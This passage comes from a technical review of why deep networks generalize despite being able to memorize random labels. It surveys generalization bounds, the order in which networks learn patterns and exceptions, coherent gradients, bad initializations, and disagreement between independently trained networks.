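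The measures were less successful with networks of different sizes. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set, yet wider networks did better on new digits. The measures fell along with test error up to 128 units, but none fully explained the improvement beyond that. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) recounts a larger comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 10,000 trained models, in which two measures that combine norms with loss curvature had rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398 with generalization. A correlation of 0.4 means that a measure puts about 70% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

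### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound should also shrink as the training set grows, because test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the margin bounds can grow instead. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, stopping each time when the network classified 99% of the examples with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as the sample size to the power −0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as the sample size to the power 0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts test error to about 37% of what it was but makes the bounds almost five times as large. With more data, the weights moved farther from their starting values, which raised the bounds by more than the extra examples lowered them. These networks were trained on one example at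 a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Their second result concerns uniform convergence, the idea behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and error on new examples for every function in a class at once. After the 2016 experiment, it seemed natural to shrink the class to the functions that training actually produces. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank it as far as possible in three constructed problems, including one with a linear classifier and one with a wide neural network. They kept only classifiers that gradient descent outputs on some training set and that have test error below a small number ε. They proved that uniform convergence still can't guarantee a gap smaller than 1 − ε.

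The bound can be vacuous even though every classifier in the set is good, because it has to hold for all of them on the same training sample. For a typical sample, the set contains a classifier that gets almost every example in that sample wrong, even though it gets almost all other examples right. Gradient descent would produce this classifier from a different sample. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the decision boundaries in their examples as simple on a large scale, with "microscopic complexities" that matter little on new data but make the bound vacuous.

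The proof covers only these constructed problems, and the researchers note that uniform convergence may still work for training with weight decay. The proof also doesn't contradict the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a bound can still fail to account for how one algorithm generalizes on one distribution of data.

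Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe a similar picture for linear regression with noisy answers. They split the fitted function into a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a "spiky" part, which absorbs the noise at the training points and changes little elsewhere. This works when the data vary strongly in a few directions, which the simple part can use, and weakly in many others, where the model can spread the noise thinly. They conjecture that deep networks have the same two parts, but their theorems are for simpler models.

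### Bounds based on how far a network can be compressed

PAC-Bayes bounds take a different approach from measuring the size of a class. Before seeing the data, one assigns a probability P(h) to every possible network h, called the prior. In the simplest version, which Wilson calls a countable hypothesis bound, a network's error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

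The proof starts with a single network chosen in advance. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, so it is unlikely to be far from the true error. The proof then divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all the networks in proportion to their prior probability. Networks with a low prior probability get a small share, so the bound on the gap between their training error and true error is looser.

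One possible prior assigns a probability of about 2^(−b) to a network that can be compressed to b bits. With 50,000 examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits then has an error of at most 26%. A network that fits 50,000 random ten-way labels must store about 166,000 bits of information about them, which raises the bound to 107%. No prior can avoid this for more than a tiny fraction of random labelings. The bound can therefore be useful for true labels and vacuous for random ones, even though the architecture and training error are the same.

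Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained useful bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They replaced the single network with a distribution over networks and adjusted that distribution to make the bound as small as possible. According to Wilson, the bounds were informative for MNIST with true labels and vacuous for MNIST with noisy ones. But they apply to a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction, not to the network that ordinary training produces. PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in the problems Nagarajan and Kolter constructed.

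Later bounds are tighter and apply to networks with fixed weights. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% probability, limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%. For comparison, small Inception's actual test error in 2016 was 14.25%. The 2022 bound is for a compressed network, but Wilson reports that newer bounds cover language models with billions of weights without this kind of compression. Some of these bounds tighten as the models grow.

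### Whether simplicity explains generalization

The 2016 paper ended by arguing that researchers had yet to find a precise formal measure under which such large networks are simple. Wilson argues that compressed size is such a measure, and that explaining the experiment never required rethinking generalization. On this view, a learner can have an enormous range of possible solutions and still generalize, as long as it has a soft inductive bias, meaning that it prefers some solutions without ruling any out.

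Wilson shows that much simpler models behave the same way. One is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each higher power, so a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 512 times as much as an equal one on x. It fits smooth data with a reasonable curve, using mostly the low powers, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Another is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that favors smooth functions. On CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels, it fitted every training label, and its test accuracy fell steadily as the number of altered labels grew, much as in the 2016 experiment.

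The polynomial has an explicit penalty, but the 2016 networks generalized without one, so their preference among solutions must come from somewhere else. Wilson suspects that it comes mostly from the architecture, and that weights that generalize well take up far more of the space of possible weights than weights that don't. Some evidence comes from a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. Wilson acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to understand how size and other factors produce such preferences.

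Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation uses the word "simplicity" for two different things. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a theorem shows that small classes generalize. The same guarantee holds for a small class of very complicated functions. Wilson's explanation is about the simplicity of a single function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They add that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

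Wilson answers the point about language by noting that translating between two programming languages requires a compiler of fixed length, typically at most on the order of kilobytes, which is negligible beside datasets that can run to terabytes. But a kilobyte matters for CIFAR-10, where adding one to the 10,000-bit description above raises the bound from 26% to about 35%.

The compression bound links a property of a single network to its error on new data. But Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it is tight only if the networks that fit the data are also probable under the prior, which is an assumption about the data. The theorem itself does not favor functions that people would call simple. For addition modulo 5, one code could assign the rule a very short codeword, while another could assign that codeword to an arbitrary table of 25 answers and use a long one for the rule. The bound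 is valid for both codes, but when the data follow the rule, only the first gives a good guarantee.

Both positions can be right, because they answer different questions. If a network fits its training data and compresses well under a code fixed in advance, the theorem limits its error, and this is enough to separate true labels from random ones. Explaining why networks that fit real photographs compress so well requires studying the photographs as well as the networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible explanations, including Batterman and Woodward's argument that natural images share statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to finding.

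## How training on noise differs from training on real data

The 2016 experiment showed that a network can memorize a whole training set, but not that networks do this when the labels are real. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic attempt to find out in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, by training the same networks on real data and on noise and comparing how training progressed as well as how it ended. The two kinds of training differed in several ways, whereas they should have looked much alike if networks stored real images one at a time. The best-known difference, which later work has mostly confirmed, is that networks fit patterns shared by many examples before they fit individual exceptions.

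Most of the tests used perceptrons with two hidden layers on MNIST digits, or a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The noise versions of these datasets had either random labels or Gaussian noise in place of the images.

### Easy and hard examples

If a network stores examples one at a time, they should all be about equally hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for one epoch in each of 100 runs, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. They counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

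Across 100 runs on real data, the network consistently classified many examples correctly and others incorrectly. With noise images, how often it classified an image correctly varied from image to image no more than chance would produce. For instance, if the network has a 10% chance of classifying each image correctly in any run, it will classify nearly all of them correctly in between 4 and 16 of the 100 runs.

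Real images with random labels varied less than correctly labeled images but more than chance would explain, which suggests that the network uses some shared patterns even when the labels are random.

### How much one example affects later training

When a network trains on an image x, its weights change, and this affects the loss at every later step. Loss-sensitivity measures the size of that effect. It is the derivative of the loss after t updates with respect to the pixels of x, added up over the pixels without regard to sign and averaged over T updates:

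$$\bar g_x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x}\right\rVert_1$$

Computing loss-sensitivity means tracing the derivative back through all the training steps. Arpit and colleagues did this for a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, trained on 1,000 digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Only some of the real digits had a high loss-sensitivity, while nearly all of the random examples did. The Gini coefficient of the sensitivities was high for real data and low for noise. This measure of inequality is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one example accounts for almost all of the total.

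One would expect this if the network learns shared patterns. Altering one ordinary 7 changes little when the network can learn the same pattern from many other 7s, but it can learn a noise image's label only from that image. However, real and random data still behaved differently when each of the 1,000 examples had its own class and the network had to tell them all apart. Loss-sensitivity therefore seems to depend partly on the images themselves, not only on whether the network memorizes them.

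### Training time and network size

Arpit and colleagues also replaced different proportions of the images with noise and counted the epochs a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding hidden units sped up training, but the benefit levelled off sooner for real data. Adding examples slowed training, much more for noise than for real data, because the network has to memorize each new noise image, while a new real image mostly repeats patterns it has already learned. The slowdown from adding examples may depend on the setup, since Attri and Guth found that a network needs fewer presentations to memorize an example as the dataset grows.

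On clean MNIST digits, networks with 4,096 units per layer came close to the best accuracy on held-out data, but with noise in the training set, larger networks did better. The researchers suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. On CIFAR-10, they saw the same trend with noise images but not with random labels.

### Decision boundaries near the data

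A decision boundary is a border in the space of possible inputs where the network's answer switches from one class to another. To give different labels to similar images, a network must run boundaries between them. Arpit and colleagues estimated how densely these boundaries pass near the data. They call an image x a critical sample if some nearby image x̂ gets a different predicted class, where "nearby" means that no pixel differs by more than r:

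$$\text{class}(\hat x) \ne \text{class}(x), \qquad \max_i |\hat x_i - x_i| \le r$$

The critical sample ratio is the share of images in a set that are critical samples, and it can be computed without the correct labels. To find x̂, the researchers repeatedly nudged the pixels in a direction that changes the output, adding some randomness to keep the search from getting stuck. Since the search can miss a nearby boundary, the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio.

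On CIFAR-10, they measured the ratio on held-out images with r set to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change too small to see. The ratio rose during training and then leveled off for both real data and noise, but it was much higher for networks trained on noise. It can therefore distinguish between networks that have the same training error.

### Patterns before exceptions

Experiments with partly corrupted labels provide the clearest evidence for the order of learning. When Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network reached high accuracy on the training set. Held-out accuracy then fell, and the critical sample ratio rose steeply, as the network fit the corrupted labels.

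Early in training, the network has learned what a 3 usually looks like, so it tends to classify a mislabeled 3 as a 3, which counts as an error on the training set. Later, it learns the wrong label for that image, and its answers on some new images get worse too. In the 2016 experiment, test error could rise because there were fewer correct labels. Within a single run, the number of correct labels is constant, so the fall in test accuracy after its peak must come from further training on the corrupted set.

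*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy on the corrupted labels rose while its accuracy on the original labels collapsed.

Wrong labels can also contain a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a perceptron on MNIST after replacing every label with a wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. No 3 was labeled 3, for example, and the network learned this pattern and applied it to new digits.

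The order of learning makes each example's loss informative early in training, even if every loss is close to zero by the end. *ChronoSelect* (2025) explains that many methods for training on unreliable labels assume that an example with a consistently small loss is probably labeled correctly. This rule can miss correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn.

### Gradients that add up

Arpit and colleagues described the order of learning without giving a mechanism. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed one. Each example has its own gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would best reduce its loss. Gradient descent adds these gradients together. Suppose examples a and b each have two equally good ways to reduce their loss, one that they share and one of their own. The sum is then

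$$g = g_{a} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b}$$

where g_ab is the shared part of each gradient, and g_a and g_b are the parts that help only one example. The weights move twice as far in the shared direction as in either of the others.

Random labels can cancel the parts of the gradient that similar examples share. If a network starts by giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, each of ten nearly identical pictures of airplanes pulls the logit of its own label up by 0.9 and the other nine logits down by 0.1. When all ten pictures are labeled "airplane", the pulls on that logit add up to 9. When each picture has a different label, every logit gets one pull of +0.9 and nine of −0.1, which add up to zero. The network can then reduce the loss only by using the differences between the pictures.

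Chatterjee and Zielinski give a small example in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. A linear model has six weights, all starting at zero, and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature that no other training example has, plus a sixth feature that predicts the answer for all of them. In the "random" dataset, the sixth feature is always zero. With the signs removed, each real example requires its own weight and the shared weight to add up to 1. The shared weight gets a push from all four examples and grows four times as fast as the others, so training ends at

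$$w_{\text{real}} = (0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0.8), \qquad w_{\text{random}} = (1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$$

A fifth example, held out from training, has a target of −1. The real solution predicts −0.8 and the random one predicts 0. The random solution would also fit the real dataset exactly, but gradient descent doesn't converge to it. Training is also faster on the real dataset, where the error shrinks five times as much per step.

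To test this in full-size networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski estimated how many examples benefit, on average, from a step along one example's gradient, counting the example itself. In the small model, this number is 2.5 for the real data and 1 for the random data. They then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet and measured it on 50,000 examples. The number was about 20 while the loss was falling. When they replaced the images with noise, it was less than 5 for most of training.

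AlexNet was an exception. The number reached 40 on noise images and was more than twice as high on real ones. But in the first layer it was close to 1 for noise, so the memorizing may have happened there while later layers treated the examples alike. An average over the whole network can hide this difference between layers.

The same account explains why some examples are easy to learn. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 on one example at a time and found no reliable difference in speed between the examples it normally learns early and those it learns late. It learned the early ones faster only when it trained on them together with many similar examples.

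Changing the gradients gives stronger evidence than measuring them. If networks learn general patterns from gradient directions that examples share, and memorize through directions specific to individual examples, then removing the specific directions should prevent memorization. Chatterjee and Zielinski divided each batch into three parts and updated each weight with the median of the three gradients instead of their average, which discards an extreme value that comes from only one part. When they replaced half the ImageNet pictures with noise, ResNet-50 learned the real pictures but not the noise, and when they used only noise, it learned nothing. With only real pictures, it still reached almost 100% training accuracy, but the generalization gap shrank only from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points, so most of the gap on real data remains even when the method blocks the memorization of noise.

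In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) calculated the effective rank of the gradients in a network's last layer, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. During training, the rank peaked at about 29 with clean labels and about 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted. It fell again once the network had fitted the corrupted labels. In most of their experiments, the examples that raised the rank most were predominantly mislabeled. These results agree with Chatterjee's account, but they cover only one layer and don't test what causes generalization.

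### When the order changes

The order in which a network fits right and wrong answers also depends on the training method. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong answers in the training set. They used full-batch training, in which every update uses all the examples, and the networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the right ones. Liu and Lu explain that when wrong answers are few, each can get a larger push from the combined gradient, and full-batch training repeats that push at every step. Small batches contain different wrong answers each time, which weakens or removes the effect.

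They also report this order on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. After one epoch, the network matched 10.87% of the corrupted labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that predicts the true digit 2.86% of the time predicts a wrong one 97.14% of the time, so it will match 10.8% of the corrupted labels by chance if they are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. By the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the corrupted ones.

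The order in which a network learns patterns also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two methods on deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions. Starting from small weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then adds weaker ones. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of the optimizer Muon, learns all the patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first.

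"Simple patterns first" may also be the wrong description. *Position* (2026), an article calling for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may favor patterns that are frequent in the training data, which in nature also tend to be simple. Coherent gradients would produce the same bias, because the gradients for a pattern add up across the examples that share it, however simple or complicated it is.

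### Dropout and the fitting of noise

Zhang and colleagues found that regularizers at their usual strengths rarely stopped networks from fitting random labels. Arpit and colleagues varied the strengths of dropout, weight decay and several kinds of added noise while training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels. Dropout was best at lowering training accuracy on random labels without lowering held-out accuracy on real data. It worked best when combined with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on images altered to change its answer.

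Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that dropout reduces memorization, this time in networks trained on true labels. He trained small networks to distinguish pullovers from coats, then trained a second classifier to predict shuffled labels from the outputs of their last hidden layer. He tested that classifier on the same pictures with 5% or 10% of the pixels rearranged. If it beat guessing, the hidden layer had kept enough detail to recognize individual pictures. That doesn't prove the original network used this detail to fit its labels.

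### What counts as memorization

Arpit and colleagues defined memorization as "the behavior exhibited by DNNs [deep neural networks] trained on noise." Under this definition, their tests can show that a network behaves differently on real data than on noise, but not that it memorizes none of the real data.

Other definitions of memorization give different answers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, describe several, including one by Feldman that compares how often a network predicts an example's training label with and without that example in the training set. Becker and colleagues found no correlation between Feldman's scores and how well their extra output layer could predict an image's random label.

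The networks in the 2017 tests were also small, although ResNet-50 later showed the same contrast on ImageNet. A more basic problem is that training on random labels is not pure memorization. Some randomly labeled images were harder to learn than others, which suggests that the network was using patterns the images share. The first-layer filters of a convolutional network trained on such images also suggest this.

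## Networks that fit the same labels and disagree on new images

In the 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared networks that had fitted different labels. A network that has learned to call a picture a dog and one that has learned to call it an airplane would be expected to differ on new pictures too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training can reach two different solutions for the same labels, which is what matters to someone looking at a low training loss. Later researchers tested this by starting networks from bad weights, and by training many networks on identical labels from ordinary random weights.

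### A bad start that training does not undo

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image classifiers in two stages. In the first, they made several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, gave every copy its own random label and trained the network to fit them all. In the second, they continued training from those weights on the original images with the correct labels. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights on the correct labels.

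With plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 100% training accuracy both from random weights and from weights that had fitted random labels. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the weights that had fitted random labels. The two networks must therefore disagree on at least 28.8% of the test images, although they agree on every training image. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures on four datasets, and the drop in test accuracy reached 40 points on CIFAR-100. They report training accuracy rather than training loss, so the losses may have differed.

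In a linear model, the effects of bad initial weights can persist after training. In the earlier example, with a single training input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, 2). If it starts from (4, −2), whose output on this input is also zero, it adds the same (1, 2) and ends at (5, 0). These weights fit the training input equally well but predict 10 instead of 4 on the new input (2, 1). Gradient descent never changes the part of the initial weights that doesn't affect the training output, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Weight decay shrinks that part, which moves the solution back toward (1, 2).

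The distances that Liu and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation, although deep networks are not linear. In the second stage, plain training moved ResNet-18's weights by only about a fifth of their final norm, compared with about 95% when training started from random weights.

The damage disappeared when they trained the second stage as practitioners usually do, with data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. These are the test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy was 100%, or within 0.01 points of it, in every case:

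| Added to plain training | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any two of the three brought the results within a point of each other. With all three, the weights moved by about 12 times their final norm. Much of that distance was shrinkage, because the norm of the weights at the start of the second stage must have been at least 11 times their norm at the end.

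Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization matters far more than researchers had thought. Zhang and colleagues had found it unnecessary for generalization, and the 84.8% in the first row is consistent with that finding. The results are compatible if plain training generalizes from an ordinary random start but can't recover from a bad one.

### Bad starts without random labels

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same result without first training on random labels, by making the random starting weights larger. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every starting scale, while test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the difference essentially unchanged.

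The remedies were also similar. A standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation removed the difference entirely, and test accuracy was 94.2%. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the spread from 26.5 points to 4.3 even at the low learning rate.

These experiments also suggest why momentum helped Liu and colleagues so much, even though it doesn't penalize anything. With batches of 16, Das and colleagues found that momentum reduced the spread from 22.8 points to 10.9, and that a learning rate ten times higher reduced it to 9.7. Momentum makes steps in a consistent direction larger, so it may work in much the same way as a higher learning rate. Neither change helped much with batches of 128.

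A milder version of the problem can occur when people keep training a network as they clean up its data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that networks first trained on partly mislabeled data and then on clean data reached near-perfect training accuracy but did worse on test images than networks trained only on clean data.

### Twenty networks per condition

Attri and Guth tested whether plain training from ordinary random weights leads to the same solution every time. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the same CIFAR-10 training set, with different random starting weights, and compared the networks' predictions after every epoch. They did this for true labels, for one fixed set of random labels, and for images made of random pixels.

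Their measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, and which is zero when the network is certain. For M networks that give the probabilities p₁ to p_M on an image, with average p̄, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\log p(k)$$

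Subtracting the networks' average entropy keeps their individual uncertainty from counting as disagreement. If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each, the average prediction has the same entropy as each network's own, so the divergence is zero. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average prediction is the same as before, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the divergence is log 2. This is about 3 on the researchers' scale, where an even spread over ten classes has an entropy of 10.

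With true labels, the networks disagreed little throughout training, on both training and test images. With random labels, they diverged for a while as they memorized, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their confidence and their disagreement both kept growing. Networks with different starting weights spread their predictions for any one test image evenly over the ten classes. Disagreement was even stronger with random pixels.

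Twenty fully confident networks that picked classes at random would average a divergence of about 8.9 rather than 10, because 20 picks rarely spread evenly over ten classes. Attri and Guth drew a reference curve for random choices at each level of confidence. The random-pixel networks followed it closely, while the random-label networks stayed somewhat below it. That gap doesn't establish that the random-label networks were biased toward the same classes, because the curve was drawn for 20 equally confident networks.

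These results show that the networks don't all memorize like the nearest-neighbor method with the same measure of similarity. If they did, they would agree on new images, however random the labels were. Each network could still work like the nearest-neighbor method if it had its own measure of similarity, which would have to depend on its starting weights.

### One way to learn and N ways to memorize

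Two earlier studies had found the same contrast with fewer networks. For *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained five networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and five on the same set of random labels. The random-label networks had nearly identical outputs on the training images but not on test images. In the later layers, the hidden activity of two random-label networks differed as much as that of a random-label network and a true-label network.

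Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, trained four networks on each set of labels: two VGG11s with different random initializations, the larger VGG13, and ResNet-32, which has a different architecture. All reached 100% training accuracy. To compare the networks on new images, they trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and searched for generated images that produced the strongest response in the first VGG11 for each class. They then showed these images to the other networks and measured how much the predicted probabilities differed.

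Predictions were almost the same across starts, sizes and architectures when the networks were trained on true labels, but differed widely with random labels, even between the two copies of VGG11. Gu and Tresp summarize this as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". Adding weight decay or augmentation did not make the memorizing networks more similar. When Gu and Tresp corrupted only some of the labels, the networks differed more as the share of random labels grew.

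The first half of that summary is too strong. The search favors pictures that the first network scores as especially typical of a class, and any good classifier should recognize a typical ship. Morcos and colleagues found that the later layers differed considerably even among networks trained on true labels. Liu and colleagues reached two solutions for the same true labels that differed by 29 points in test accuracy, so "one way" can hold only for networks with ordinary initialization and training.

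Networks trained on real labels also resemble one another during training. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded which images each copy classified correctly after each epoch. At most points in training, nearly all the copies got a given image right or nearly all got it wrong. Copies that got an image wrong usually gave it the same wrong label. ResNet-50 and AlexNet also learned the images in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, although AlexNet was much less accurate.

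When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of a smaller set of mammal pictures, 100 networks memorized them in different orders. But a lack of shared order doesn't prove that networks are memorizing. Networks that learned to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of points also seemed to learn the examples in independent orders, although that task had a real pattern to find.

### Estimating test error from disagreement

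Networks trained on true labels disagree less partly because they are more accurate. Two networks that are each right on 85% of images can differ on at most 30% of them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the general point that networks that predict the correct class necessarily agree more often. So the low disagreement is not independent evidence that the networks found the same solution.

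Disagreement between networks can also help estimate their test error without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often their answers differed on unlabeled test images. The disagreement rate was close to the test error rate, although two networks with the same error rate could in principle disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate. For ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, networks with different starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images.

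Jiang and colleagues proved that the error rate and the disagreement rate on new images are equal on average if the networks as a group are calibrated, meaning that the share of networks choosing a class matches how often that class is correct. Among all the images that 80% of a calibrated group call "cat" and 20% call "dog", 80% show cats and 20% show dogs. A randomly chosen network is wrong on these images with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability, because the second network's answers follow the same 80–20 split as the true classes.

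The rate at which two networks disagree matches their error rate even when the labels are random. If each network's answer to a new image is equally likely to be any of ten classes, the two disagree 90% of the time, and each is wrong 90% of the time.

Nakkiran and Bansal (*Distributional Generalization*, 2020) had already found that pairs of networks trained on separate datasets disagreed at a rate matching their test error. They also found that networks that fit their training data exactly tend to reproduce its labeling errors on test data in the same proportions. When they labeled 30% of the training dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats, a ResNet classified roughly 30% of the test dogs as cats. This suggests that disagreement can miss errors the networks share. If someone labeled every training dog a cat, networks would presumably agree on "cat" for new dogs and be wrong each time.

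In that case, the networks would not be calibrated, but discovering this would require correct labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular because anyone with those labels could calculate the test error directly. They also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and worse again on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from their theorem when to expect calibration.

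Disagreement can still be informative where the theorem doesn't apply. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy on data unlike the training set. Calibration failed on two such datasets, but agreement still ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. The correlation was higher on the dataset with worse calibration.

However, agreement between networks doesn't show whether they use a rule, because two identical nearest-neighbor classifiers also agree on every input, including those they misclassify.

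### Network width and the size of the training set

The disagreement on new images shows that memorizing networks don't share one solution, but it doesn't show whether each network stores its examples independently. To look for evidence of this, Attri and Guth varied the number of training images from 3,125 to 50,000. They trained networks of eight widths and stopped each run at 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs.

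The width a network needed to fit its training set grew roughly as a power of the number of training images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the exponent was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels, and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. Fitting 16 times as many images therefore required a network about 1.7 to 3 times as wide with true labels, 3 times as wide with random labels, and 4 to 7 times as wide with random pixels.

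The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the random-label networks needed about nine times as many weights for 16 times as many images. If each label required a fixed number of weights, they would have needed 16 times as many weights. Training was limited to 100 epochs, so these exponents describe what a network can fit in that time, which may be less than it can hold.

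### Why larger datasets needed fewer presentations

The number of epochs is also the number of times a network sees each training image. If a network stored every image separately, adding unrelated images should not reduce the number of presentations that each one needs. If the images competed for space, the number should rise. Attri and Guth found that it fell. With the fixed settings, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images followed the formula

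$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, while a, the number of presentations that the formula predicts for an extremely large dataset, varied. With b set to 75,000, the formula gives these values:

| Training data | a | Presentations with 3,125 images | Presentations with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
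| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

A decline is expected with true labels, because each new picture of a ship helps the network label the other ships. With random labels, and especially with random pixels, one image's label carries no information about another's. Attri and Guth therefore conclude that networks don't memorize examples completely independently, although they don't identify a mechanism.

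The formula also fits a less surprising explanation. Each update used 108 images, so b/n epochs is about 700 updates, whatever the size of the dataset. The formula would therefore hold if training always began with a start-up phase of about 700 updates and then needed a fixed number of passes through the images. On 3,125 images, 700 updates take 24 epochs, but on 50,000 they take 1.5. A start-up phase that depends mainly on the network would also explain why b hardly differs between the three conditions.

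On this reading, the examples together bring the weights into a state from which the network can fit labels quickly. That is a form of dependence between examples, but the network could still store each label separately afterward. These single runs can't show whether this reading is correct, and Attri and Guth offer the formula only as a description of their results.

This decline is the opposite of the slowdown that Arpit and colleagues found when they added examples. The conflict could come from differences in setup, since they trained a perceptron rather than a convolutional network and counted the epochs to 100% accuracy. That count depends on the slowest example, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain a very slow one. But the 100% threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Attri and Guth also saw the number of presentations fall when they used it for random labels. A shortage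 of weights is not an obvious explanation either, since the perceptron had about 20 million weights, or 400 for each of 50,000 images.

The batch size and learning rate seem to matter more. In a second set of runs, Attri and Guth increased both in proportion to the size of the dataset. The number of presentations still fell for random labels, but with random pixels, larger datasets no longer had an advantage, and the networks did not completely fit the three largest sets within 100 epochs.

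## What networks learn about images when the labels are random

Attri and Guth's results would make sense if fitting any set of labels made it easier to fit others. Researchers have tested this by training a network on random labels and then giving it a new task. The results suggest that the network also learns regularities in the images, which are real photographs even though the labels are random.

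### Starting a new task from random labels

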